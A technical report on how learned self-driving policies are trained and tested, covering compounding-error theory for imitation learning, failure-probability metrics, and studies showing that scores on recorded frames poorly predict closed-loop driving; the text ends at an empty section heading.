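# Testing learned self-driving policies in rare situations: whole drives versus single frames

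## How learned driving policies are trained, scored and tested

A driving policy is a function that takes in what a car observes and returns a control action or a short planned path. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network that developers train on data or in simulation, instead of writing the driving rules by hand. A learned policy can match a human driver on almost every frame (one recorded moment) and still crash, because each action changes what the car meets next. Researchers therefore test policies on whole drives as well as on single frames. They pay particular attention to rare situations, because training data and ordinary test driving contain few of them.

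*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple formal model of driving in discrete time steps. At each step, the policy receives an observation, which may include camera images, depth maps, speed and a GPS reading, and returns an action consisting of three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. Many newer policies instead return a planned path for the next few seconds, which a conventional controller turns into steering and pedal commands.

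The older way to build a self-driving car is to divide the work into modules, usually sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a small system of this kind. One network labels each pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other static object. A hand-written planner then picks one of five modes, such as "left turn" or "hazard stop", and sets points for the car to aim at, and a standard feedback controller steers towards them. Engineers can trace a fault in such a system to one module, but an early mistake, such as a misread traffic light, affects the modules that follow.

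An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping from observation to driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the label no longer implies a network without internal structure. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end system, still detects objects, tracks them and predicts their movements, but its designers organised all these tasks around the final planned path. Some learned planners are given the positions of other road users and never process a camera image. The difficulty with single-frame tests applies to these planners too, since their outputs also move the car.

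### Three ways to train a policy

Behaviour cloning is the simplest training method. Developers collect pairs of observations and human actions, then use ordinary supervised learning to train the network to predict the action from the observation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used about 14 hours of driving. They added a command such as "turn left at the next intersection" to each pair, because the same view of a junction can precede a left turn on one trip and a right turn on another. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Karkus, Igl and colleagues, describes behaviour cloning as the dominant approach. It identifies the method's basic weakness as treating training samples as independent in time, when on the road each action influences the next observation. The car can drift into situations that the human drivers never recorded (covariate shift), where its errors may compound.

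In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives during training, and the training procedure corrects it towards human behaviour wherever its own actions have taken it, without using a task reward. The difficulty is deciding what a human would have done in a position that no human driver was in. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) separates two cases. If an expert is available during training, developers can ask the expert for the right action in each new situation, as in the DAgger method. If they have only old recordings, they must use those to guide the policy back towards human driving.

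Current training often combines these methods. *Lao Siji* (2026), an adaptation of the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, trains on 103,000 frames of human driving with the human's actual path as the target. It adds frames in which the developers have shifted the car away from its recorded position but kept the human's path as the target, so the network has examples of steering back. Other samples come from the policy's own driving. Some of those have a teacher's path as the target, and some have no target, only a penalty computed against road edges, lanes and other road users.

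Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. The policy drives in simulation, a formula assigns a reward to each step, and the algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a formula with five terms. It rewarded speed and distance covered towards the goal, and subtracted for collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane. Each practice drive ended when the car reached its goal, hit something or ran out of time. Training took 10 million simulation steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving, which they considered little for this method. Guan and colleagues think reinforcement learning is most useful as an addition to imitation, for handling interaction with traffic and recovering from the policy's own errors. Developers who combine the two commonly train the policy by imitation first and with rewards afterwards.

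### Scoring a drive and scoring a frame

When a policy drives for a stretch of time, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The horizon, T, is the number of decision steps over which the drive counts. A reward r is the number assigned to one step, and the return is the sum of rewards along the trajectory. Because traffic, weather and starting points vary, the usual score of a policy is its expected return:

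J = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, an event 30 seconds ahead has a weight of about 0.05, so a 100-point crash penalty reduces the total by only about 5 points. Discounting can make training easier, but there is little reason to treat a late crash as a small one in a safety test.

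To compute the average error over recorded frames, a tester runs the policy on each of N recorded observations, measures how far each output is from the human's action, and averages the N distances. These observations all come from the human's driving, whereas the expectation in J is over trajectories that the policy itself produces. The frame average also does not depend on the order of the frames.

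Two drives can have the same mean absolute heading error of 1 degree and end differently, because the order of the errors matters. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) for 4 seconds with its heading always 1 degree too far left. It covers 60 metres and moves 60 × sin 1°, or about 1.05 metres, sideways. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line. If the 1-degree error instead switches between left and right every 0.1 seconds, each interval moves the car 1.5 × sin 1°, or about 2.6 centimetres, sideways, and the next interval brings it back.

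If the errors kept their sign, these two drives would have different averages, 1 degree and zero. But two seconds of error to the left followed by two seconds to the right would also average zero, even though the car is half a metre off its line at the midpoint.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses recorded data, so the policy's actions do not change what it observes next. For planned paths, testers usually report displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path the recorded driver took. This measure registers a steady drift within one plan, but each new plan starts from the human's recorded position, so the drift does not carry over. Displacement error also penalises a plan for differing from the human's even when both are safe, as *NAVSIM* (2024) stresses, and its link with actual driving quality is weak.

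In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the policy's actions, and the car's new position determines the next observation, so a policy that drifts must continue from the position it drifted to. The tester must also choose how other road users behave. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, a recorded car behind may hit it, and the simulator registers a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided. Reactive traffic responds to the tested car, but how well it does so depends on the model that controls it.

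Four test platforms recur in this field:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator of towns with traffic and pedestrians, in which the policy receives simulated sensor readings and its commands move the car.
- nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, introduced, combines 1,282 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore with a simulator that supports open-loop tests and closed-loop tests with either log replay or reactive traffic.
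- NAVSIM gives the policy real sensor data from one moment, holds its planned path fixed for 4 seconds against replayed traffic, and scores the outcome for collisions, leaving the road, progress, safety margins and comfort.
- Bench2Drive, from Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, is a set of 220 routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation, and Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, call it the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving.

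NAVSIM has features of both types of test. It simulates the consequences of a plan, but the policy makes only one decision and never responds to what follows, so it is open-loop as this report uses the term.

### Why a high expected return can hide a rare crash

Closed-loop driving lets testers measure return, but a policy with a higher return is not necessarily safer. Suppose that a completed trip earns 10 points and a crash subtracts 100. Policy A crashes once in 10,000 trips, which lowers its average by 100/10,000 = 0.01 points, to about 9.99. Policy B drives more slowly, never crashes and averages 9.9 points. A ranks higher by expected return, although it would crash about 100 times in a million trips.

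A heavier penalty changes the ranking in this example once it exceeds about 1,000 points per crash, but the problem remains. With a penalty of 10,000 points, a fast policy that crashes once in a million trips again averages 9.99 and beats B. Any finite penalty equates a crash with some amount of lost time, so a reader can't tell from the average alone how often a policy crashes or how much time it saves.

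Benchmark scores can also change very little after a rare failure. In nuPlan, an at-fault collision can reduce a scenario's score to zero, but the planner's final score is the mean over all scenarios. A planner that would otherwise score 0.95 on each of 1,000 scenarios falls only to about 0.949 after one such collision.

Validation, the work of checking that a system is fit for the conditions in which it will operate, therefore also needs a failure probability. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as the expected value of an indicator:

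P(fail) = E[ 1 if the trajectory contains a failure, 0 otherwise ]

The failure probability is 0.0001 for policy A and zero for policy B. It is still an average, but speed and comfort can no longer offset a crash. It is meaningful only once the tester has stated what counts as a failure and what distribution of situations the drives come from. Testers also need to report progress, because a car that stays parked may have a very low failure probability.

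### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Corso and colleagues describe a framework in which a simulator runs the policy while a second program chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise, bad weather or the movements of other road users. In falsification, the second program searches for any sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. A variant searches for the most probable such sequence. Either way, engineers get a specific failure that they can replay and try to fix.

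Estimating the failure probability means accounting for every failing sequence, weighted by how likely it is in the real environment. Corso and colleagues consider this estimate the result that matters for acceptance and certification, and search results cannot replace it. If a search program steers towards collisions and produces 50 in 1,000 runs, the failure rate on the road is not 5 per cent, because the program chose those runs for being bad. Common search methods also usually cover only a limited part of the space of failures, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists as an open question how sure anyone can be of a system's safety when a search finds no failures.

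A scenario is rare if it has a low probability in ordinary driving, whether or not it is dangerous. A horse-drawn carriage on an empty road is rare but poses little danger, while hard braking by the car in front is common in city traffic and can easily cause a crash. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) rates a scenario's value for training with a weighted sum that has separate terms for risk, rarity and the model's uncertainty.

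However, they measure rarity by distance from the training data, not by how rarely a situation occurs on the road. Night driving, for example, is common, but Karnchanachari and colleagues left it out of nuPlan, along with heavy rain, because those conditions would have harmed their automatic labelling.

Difficulty is separate from rarity and danger. NAVSIM reports that a trivial baseline, which holds speed and heading constant, scored 79 per cent on unfiltered data, against 91 per cent for human drivers. The benchmark excludes scenes that the baseline handled well and scenes where the recorded human scored poorly, which lowered the baseline's score to 22 per cent and raised the human score to 95. The remaining scenes are harder, but many are ordinary turns, and the filter did not select for rarity or danger.

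How much a situation adds to the failure probability depends on how often it arises and how often the policy fails in it. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 trips and causes a crash half the time adds one crash per 20,000 trips. So does a manoeuvre that occurs once per trip and causes a crash once in 20,000 attempts.

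## Theory of how small errors build up over a drive

A policy that makes a mistake on one frame in a thousand may complete a drive nearly as well as the human it learned from, or it may leave its lane early and never return. Several theorems bound how much such mistakes can worsen the drive. They differ mainly in where the error is measured and in their assumptions about recovery.

Besides the horizon T, two quantities recur in these results. The per-step error ε is the probability, averaged over the steps, that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, the driver it learned to imitate. Each step also has a cost, the opposite of a reward, between 0 and 1, and C(π) is the expected total cost of a drive by policy π. The recovery cost u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

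### Errors in the states the expert visits

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a policy has error ε on the states the expert visits, then

C(π) ≤ C(expert) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the policy acts exactly as the expert would, so it is still in the expert's states and the measured error rate ε applies. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the mistake, the car may be in a state the expert never visited, where ε does not measure the policy's error rate, and each of the remaining steps (at most T) may add a cost of 1. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound, T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T.

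Take T = 100, which is 10 seconds at ten decisions a second, and ε = 0.001. Suppose first that the policy never undoes a mistake, so every step from the first mistake onwards is bad. The probability that step t is bad is then 1 − 0.999^t. Adding this up over the 100 steps gives an average of about 4.9 bad steps per drive. The bound is 10 because it allows for all the mistakes to come at the start, whereas a mistake halfway through affects only the remaining half of the drive.

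Now suppose every mistake lasts 5 steps before the car is back where it should be. The policy makes about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes per drive, so a drive has about 0.5 bad steps on average. Per-frame accuracy on frames from the expert's driving is 99.9 per cent in both cases.

The average of 4.9 bad steps also doesn't show how much drives differ. About 90.5 per cent of them contain no mistakes, and the other 9.5 per cent average about 51 bad steps. The gap between the two policies widens on longer drives. With T = 1,000, the policy that never recovers averages about 368 bad steps, and the one that recovers within 5 steps averages about 5.

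### Errors in the states the policy visits

Ross and colleagues get a better bound by measuring ε on the states the policy itself reaches. Their proof compares the policy with the expert by swapping one for the other, one step at a time.

1. Let π₍t₎ be a mixed driver that follows the policy for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Then π₍T₎ is the policy alone, and π₍0₎ is the expert alone.
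2. The difference in cost between policy and expert is the sum of the differences between neighbouring mixed drivers:

   C(π) − C(expert) = [C(π₍1₎) − C(π₍0₎)] + [C(π₍2₎) − C(π₍1₎)] + … + [C(π₍T₎) − C(π₍T−1₎)]

3. Consider one bracket, C(π₍t₎) − C(π₍t−1₎). Both drivers follow the policy up to step t − 1, so they arrive at step t in the same states, and these are states the policy produced. From step t + 1 onwards, the expert drives in both cases. Only the action at step t can differ.
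4. If the policy chooses the expert's action at step t, the bracket adds nothing. If it chooses another, the added cost is at most u, by the definition of u. With a probability εₜ of disagreement at step t, the bracket is at most uεₜ.
5. Adding the T brackets gives u(ε₁ + … + ε_T), and since ε is the average of the εₜ,

   C(π) ≤ C(expert) + uTε

If the expert can always return to its usual states within a few steps, u does not grow with the length of the drive, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. In the worst case u is about as large as T, and the bound is no better than T²ε.

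The two bounds use different values of ε, which helps to explain why a car may fail to recover. If the policy that never recovers chooses a wrong action at each of its 4.9 bad steps, its error is 0.1 per cent on the expert's states but 4.9 per cent on its own. On a wide, empty road, an expert could steer the same car back within a second or two, so u is small and the failure to recover comes from what the policy has learned. More training data from off-centre positions could help. On an icy bend, u may be large, and even perfect driving after the mistake might not save the car, so the policy has to avoid the mistake.

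u is a maximum over all the states the policy can reach, so a single dangerous situation can determine it. Drifting 10 centimetres in an empty lane has almost no effect on the rest of the drive, but pulling out in front of a lorry may end it. A policy can therefore recover well from nearly all its mistakes and still have a large u.

### How DAgger collects the missing states

Behaviour cloning controls the error only on the expert's states. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues designed to control it on the policy's own states:

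1. The expert drives, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy drives, and the developers record the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert may make some of the decisions, since a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in irrelevant states.
3. The expert labels each recorded state with the action it would have taken there.
4. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
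5. After N rounds they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The guarantee depends on ε_N, the lowest average error that any single policy in the chosen class could achieve over the states from all N rounds. If N grows roughly in proportion to uT, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

C(π) ≤ C(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

The proof treats each round as a move in a repeated game. The learner picks a policy, which is then scored on how badly it imitates the expert in the states it visits. Choosing the policy that best fits all past rounds is a "no-regret" strategy, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Some policy in the sequence must do at least as well as the average.

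This version of the theorem assumes unlimited driving data in each round and a strongly convex loss function. It also does not guarantee that ε_N is small. A network that can imitate a driver in the middle of the lane may not be able to do so in all the positions that early, clumsy policies reach. The expert must also label states while the learned policy is driving, which is easy for a planning program but awkward for a person. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a driving game and other tasks, and a later section describes the results.

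### Conditions under which longer drives do no extra harm

For over a decade, many researchers took the T² term as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than this suggests under four conditions:

- The developers train with log loss, which penalises the policy by log(1/p) when it gave probability p to the expert's action.
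- The policy class is realizable, meaning that some setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly.
- The policy shares its parameters across time, so that the same network acts at every step.
- The total reward over a drive lies between 0 and a fixed number R.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, n recorded drives and a class of |Π| candidate policies, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

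expected return of expert − expected return of policy ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

T does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1 point, then R = T, so the loss grows in proportion to T, whereas the older analysis gave T².

The improvement comes from counting mistakes per drive instead of per frame. Let q be the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a drive. It is the same whether the policy or the expert is driving, because the two drives are identical until the first disagreement. The loss in return is at most Rq. Minimising log loss amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole recorded drives, so training on n drives limits q to roughly log|Π|/n, regardless of the drives' length.

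The older analysis reached T² by combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. The first is that per-step error is as high as the per-drive figure q, which requires a bad drive to be wrong at nearly every step. The second is that the same per-step error affects T times as many drives, which happens only when each of those drives contains a single mistake.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. For a policy with a known ε of 0.001 on the expert's frames, T²ε still limits how much error can build up over a drive. The new theorem concerns how good a policy developers can expect to get from n recorded drives.

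Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on this rate for every policy class, even when u = 1. Interaction can still help in particular cases, and they construct a two-step problem where it does. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but correcting a wrong first action is simple. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it.

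Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon. In a toy driving task, where a car moves forward through a grid and changes lanes to avoid obstacles, performance fell slightly on longer routes. They attribute this to longer routes requiring a more complex expert.

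### When the conditions fail

Human drivers do not always act the same way in the same state. Drivers differ in which gaps in traffic they accept, and the same driver may accept a gap one day and refuse it another. When the expert's actions vary like this, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If every step can earn reward, the number of recorded drives needed can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues show that the growth is linear in T when no single action changes the later return by much.

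Realizability, meaning whether the policy class can represent the expert exactly, matters even more. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study classes that cannot. Even when some policy in the class is close to the expert over whole drives, training with log loss can select one whose distance from the expert grows in proportion to T. In the worst case, every method that sums a loss over separate steps has this weakness, including interactive methods. A different estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute.

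One proposed cause of a policy's errors is that the expert it imitates acts on information the policy lacks. A driver may slow down for a cyclist who disappeared behind a van three seconds ago. A network that receives only the current camera image can't reproduce that behaviour, however much data it trains on.

The comparison with DAgger also depends on how one counts the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count labelled drives. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states, and analyse a version of DAgger that asks the expert about one state per round. They assume a realizable class and an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. Their guarantee is better than behaviour cloning's if labelling a state takes the expert well under R/u times as much work as demonstrating a frame. With R = 100 and u = 5, the two guarantees break even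 when a label takes about as much work as 20 demonstrated frames. In simulated robot tasks, the method often matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labelled states.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

The results so far count how often the policy disagrees with the expert, which makes sense when actions come from a short list, but steering angles are continuous. A policy that steers 2.01 degrees where the expert steers 2.00 counts as disagreeing, so ε can be 100 per cent even when every error is tiny, and the bound T²ε then rules out no outcome. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple family of functions that a learner can approximate to within 1/n from n exact examples, yet still disagree with the true value almost everywhere. They therefore measure the size of the action error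 instead of its frequency.

On this measure, error grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. The theorem concerns systems that look benign because the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. The expert is smooth and always acts the same way in the same state. Even so, for some of these systems, the error of any smooth policy that responds only to the current state is at least about 1.05^T times larger when it runs for T steps than on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor is about 130 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200. The theorem also covers policies with added random noise, provided the noise does not depend on the state.

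Small errors build up because a learner who has seen only good driving may not know which way to steer to correct them. For example, someone who has only watched a driver reverse a trailer in a straight line has never seen the trailer swing, so they do not know that the steering works the opposite way from a car's.

Simchowitz and colleagues give a one-dimensional version, which can be written with numbers as

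x_next = ±1.1x + a

where x is the car's deviation, a is the correction, and the learner does not know the sign. If the sign is plus, the correction a = −1.1x removes the deviation in one step. If it is minus, the same correction multiplies the deviation by −2.2, and 1 millimetre becomes about 2.7 metres after ten steps. Any correction of the form a = kx makes the deviation grow by at least 10 per cent per step under one of the two signs.

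This small system is unstable without control. The main theorem instead uses a pair of systems that would each settle if left alone, but imitating the expert closely prevents one of them from settling. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the construction, random control inputs did better than every learned policy, and the loss measured when running the policies rose during training while the validation error fell.

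Their result is stronger when the dynamics may be unstable without the expert's corrections. No method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid exponential growth in error in every such system, whatever kind of policy it uses and however it trains. Overcoming this limit requires different data or further interaction.

### Ways to avoid exponential growth

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations spread out enough around the usual path and the expert reliably corrects deviations. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) obtain such data by adding random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the recordings include small deviations and the expert's responses to them. Unlike DAgger's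 guarantee, theirs does not require repeated rounds of questions to the expert. The shifted frames used to train *Lao Siji* serve a similar purpose, but its developers create them by altering the recordings afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when disturbances die out without control, changing the policy is enough to keep small errors from building up. The changed policy predicts a short sequence of actions (a chunk) and carries out the whole sequence before using a new observation, so it has fewer chances to react wrongly to its own errors.

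Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, question whether policies need to commit to chunks of several actions at once. In their worst case, errors over T steps grow as 2^T for a policy that chooses one action at a time from the current state, and as (k+1)^(T/k) for a policy that chooses chunks of k actions. With T = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10³⁰ against 3 × 10¹⁰, though neither number is a forecast for a real machine. A policy that chooses a new action at every step from an observation k steps old has the same bound as chunking, because the older state has had less time to accumulate error. Across 90 simulated manipulation tasks, the ordinary policy succeeded 69 per cent of the time, the chunked policy 89 per cent and the policy with delayed observations 94 per cent.

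Such a delay matters more for a car than for a robot arm at a table. A car acting on a view that is a second old responds a second late when the car in front brakes. Many driving policies return a path several seconds long, but a car that replans ten times a second follows only the start of each path, so the theorem about completed chunks does not cover it.

Another option is to divide continuous actions into bins and train with log loss on the bins. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) prove that the rounding error then grows only polynomially with the horizon, under two conditions. Disturbances must die out when the expert drives, and the binned policy must, with high probability, choose nearly the same action in any two nearby states. They show that ordinary smoothness is too weak by giving an example in which the error still grows exponentially.

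### Which assumptions resemble driving

| Assumption | Results that use it | How well it fits driving |
|---|---|---|
| The policy class contains the expert | Foster and colleagues; Li and Zhang | Doubtful, since people use memory, sound and eye contact that a policy may lack |
| One network acts at every step | Foster and colleagues | Good |
| Total reward has a fixed limit | Foster and colleagues | Good for "did this drive contain a crash?", poor for costs that add up every second |
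| The expert always acts the same way in the same state | Foster and colleagues for the faster rate; Li and Zhang | Poor |
| Actions come from a finite list | Useful forms of T²ε and uTε | Fits policies that choose among bins or fixed paths, but not raw steering |
| Disturbances die out without control | Zhang and colleagues for chunks | Partial |
| The expert can label the policy's own states | Ross and colleagues; Li and Zhang | Feasible in simulation with a planning program, expensive with people |

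Stability is the hardest of these to judge. If a car's heading is 1 degree off and nothing corrects it, the sideways offset grows in proportion to time, as in the earlier example of a steady drift, and the sum of these offsets over the drive grows with the square of time. The disturbance neither dies out nor grows exponentially, so for simple lane keeping, the total error resembles T²ε more than 1.05^T.

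How errors build up also depends on what the policy outputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for robot arms, a low-level controller that tracks a desired position can stabilise the system the policy acts on. A controller that steers a car along a planned path does the same, but only for the car's own motion. If the policy starts each new path from the car's current position, the controller won't correct a drift in the paths. It also doesn't control other road users. Braking late can leave less room for the next decision, and a small error may well grow quickly near the limit of tyre grip.

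Foster and colleagues' result looks the most favourable to behaviour cloning, and it applies directly to failure probability. If a drive scores 1 when it contains no failure and 0 otherwise, then R = 1, and the policy's failure probability exceeds the expert's by at most 8 log(2|Π|/δ)/n, for drives of any length.

Guarantees about rare failures, however, require many drives. With 110 candidate policies and 99 per cent confidence, the logarithm is about 10, and guaranteeing an excess of less than one failure in 10,000 drives takes about 800,000 recorded drives. A neural network can represent far more than 110 policies. These are worst-case figures, and actual training may need much less data. But if each drive independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a particular situation, there is a 37 per cent chance that a set of 10,000 recorded drives will not contain it.

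### What the theory implies for reward training

Reward training removes one source of these problems because the policy drives during training and learns from the states its own mistakes lead to. It can therefore discover how to recover without an expert's label. The return also reflects how serious each mistake is, whereas ε counts a harmless disagreement about lane position the same as a fatal one about braking.

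In AggreVaTe, an imitation learning method, the expert gives the long-run cost of each available action as well as naming the preferred action. Foster and colleagues construct problems in which these costs help greatly, but only if the learner also visits states through its own actions. Adding the costs to recordings of the expert brings no such benefit.

Using rewards is not enough by itself, because the negative results of Simchowitz and colleagues also apply to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of expert recordings and never lets the policy drive. The results do not establish how much online interaction, such as fine-tuning with rewards, helps when actions are continuous. So the theorems give a reason to expect better recovery from a policy that practised in simulation, but they do not guarantee it.

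The reward formula and the situations in the simulator also affect what the policy learns. Crashes in a rare situation barely lower the expected return, as with policy A in the previous section, so the reward for driving slightly faster elsewhere could outweigh them. If the simulator never produces the situation, training does not penalize crashes in it.

As the policy improves, it makes fewer early mistakes, so it can get less practice in recovering from them. If a gust of wind or another driver later pushes the car into the kind of state that follows such a mistake, the policy may have little recent experience of it, unless the developers start some training drives there.

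## Whether scores on recorded driving predict how a policy drives

The theorems limit how much single-frame errors can worsen a drive, but they don't establish how well a network's score on recorded frames predicts its driving. Researchers measure this by scoring the same policies on recorded data and in closed-loop drives, then correlating the two sets of scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's, written ρ, compares only the rankings. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation of the kind measured. A useful error measure correlates negatively with driving quality, and researchers often quote its coefficient without the minus sign.

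### Steering error and completed trips in CARLA

Codevilla, López and colleagues made an early comparison in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018). They trained 45 networks by behaviour cloning in CARLA, varying the amount of driving data (0.2 to 80 hours), the cameras, the network depth and the loss function. They tested each network at several stages of training. The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. In the driving test, each network attempted 25 trips through traffic, in a town and weather absent from the training data. Its success rate was the share of trips it completed.

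The standard offline score, the mean squared steering error on frames from a forward-facing camera, had a correlation of only 0.39 with the success rate. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the validation frames came from drives in which random noise had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when the validation data included two side cameras, turned 30 degrees to the left and right. A side camera shows roughly what the front camera would show if the car had turned away from its lane, so low error on those frames is some evidence that the network can steer back.

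Changing the error measure also helped, even with the front camera alone. Absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than squared error, raised the correlation to 0.61. Sorting each steering command into left, straight or right and counting the disagreements raised it to 0.65. Counting the frames on which the error exceeded a set fraction of the expert's steering angle raised it to 0.64.

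Codevilla and colleagues also tried adding up signed errors over successive frames, so that a steady bias would count for more than alternating errors, as in the earlier heading example. This did not improve the correlation, probably because the errors were still measured on the expert's frames. The sum therefore did not include how the network would respond after its own drift had changed the view.

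Two of the networks had similar prediction errors but drove very differently. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Their steering outputs on the recorded data were similar, apart from one brief, large error in a turn.

The choice of measure would also have affected a developer's decisions. In 12 comparisons between design options, choosing by squared error gave the option with the best success rate 6 times, and choosing by the relative-error count gave it 10 times. However, the success rates are based on 25 trips, so a single trip changes a rate by 4 percentage points. The correlations also cover only the better half of the networks by offline score, and several points can come from the same network at different stages. The values of 0.39 and 0.77 describe this collection of networks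 and may not be the same elsewhere.

### Planners that match the human and drive badly

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores were inversely related on nuPlan. They ran 1,118 scenarios and gave the planners exact maps and the exact positions of other road users. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human driver's path and heading over 8 seconds. The closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulations and covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, speed limits and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

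| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own motion as input | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, from the lane centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules for following the car in front | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules that simulate 15 options and pick the best | 42 | 92 |
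| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a network adjusting the later part of the path | 84 | 92 |

Across the first six planners, ρ is about −0.77. Adding the seventh changes it to about −0.35, so the coefficient depends heavily on which planners the researchers included.

PDM-Hybrid gives much firmer evidence than the coefficient does. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's path and uses a network to move the rest closer to what a human would have done. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives the same as with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

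The table is weaker evidence that rule-based planners drive better than neural networks. PDM-Closed chooses among its options using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score, and it has the exact positions of everything around it, which a car on the road would not have.

A planner can score well on recorded drives without using camera images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. The network received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a command such as "turn left". Its average displacement error over the next three seconds was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a full camera-based planner, when VAD also received the car's motion.

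Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones made its object detection and road mapping fail completely, but raised its displacement error only to 0.46 metres. Halving its speed reading, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 metres.

Part of the explanation is that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. The recorded speed and acceleration also reflect the human driver's decisions. A driver who has seen a red light is already slowing down, so a network can predict the stop from the deceleration without detecting the light. In a closed-loop drive, the deceleration comes from the policy's own earlier actions, so it doesn't reveal what a human driver saw. The nuPlan results are consistent with this. Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open that did not use the centre line. Adding two seconds of the car's past motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72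 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38.

Li and colleagues ran no closed-loop tests, so they did not measure how badly the network without images would drive. They added a second open-loop measure, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road. The network without images did worse on this than VAD, at 2.93 per cent against 2.47. UniAD has an optional step that moves planned paths away from other road users. This step reduced predicted collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent.

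### Longer routes and small real vehicles

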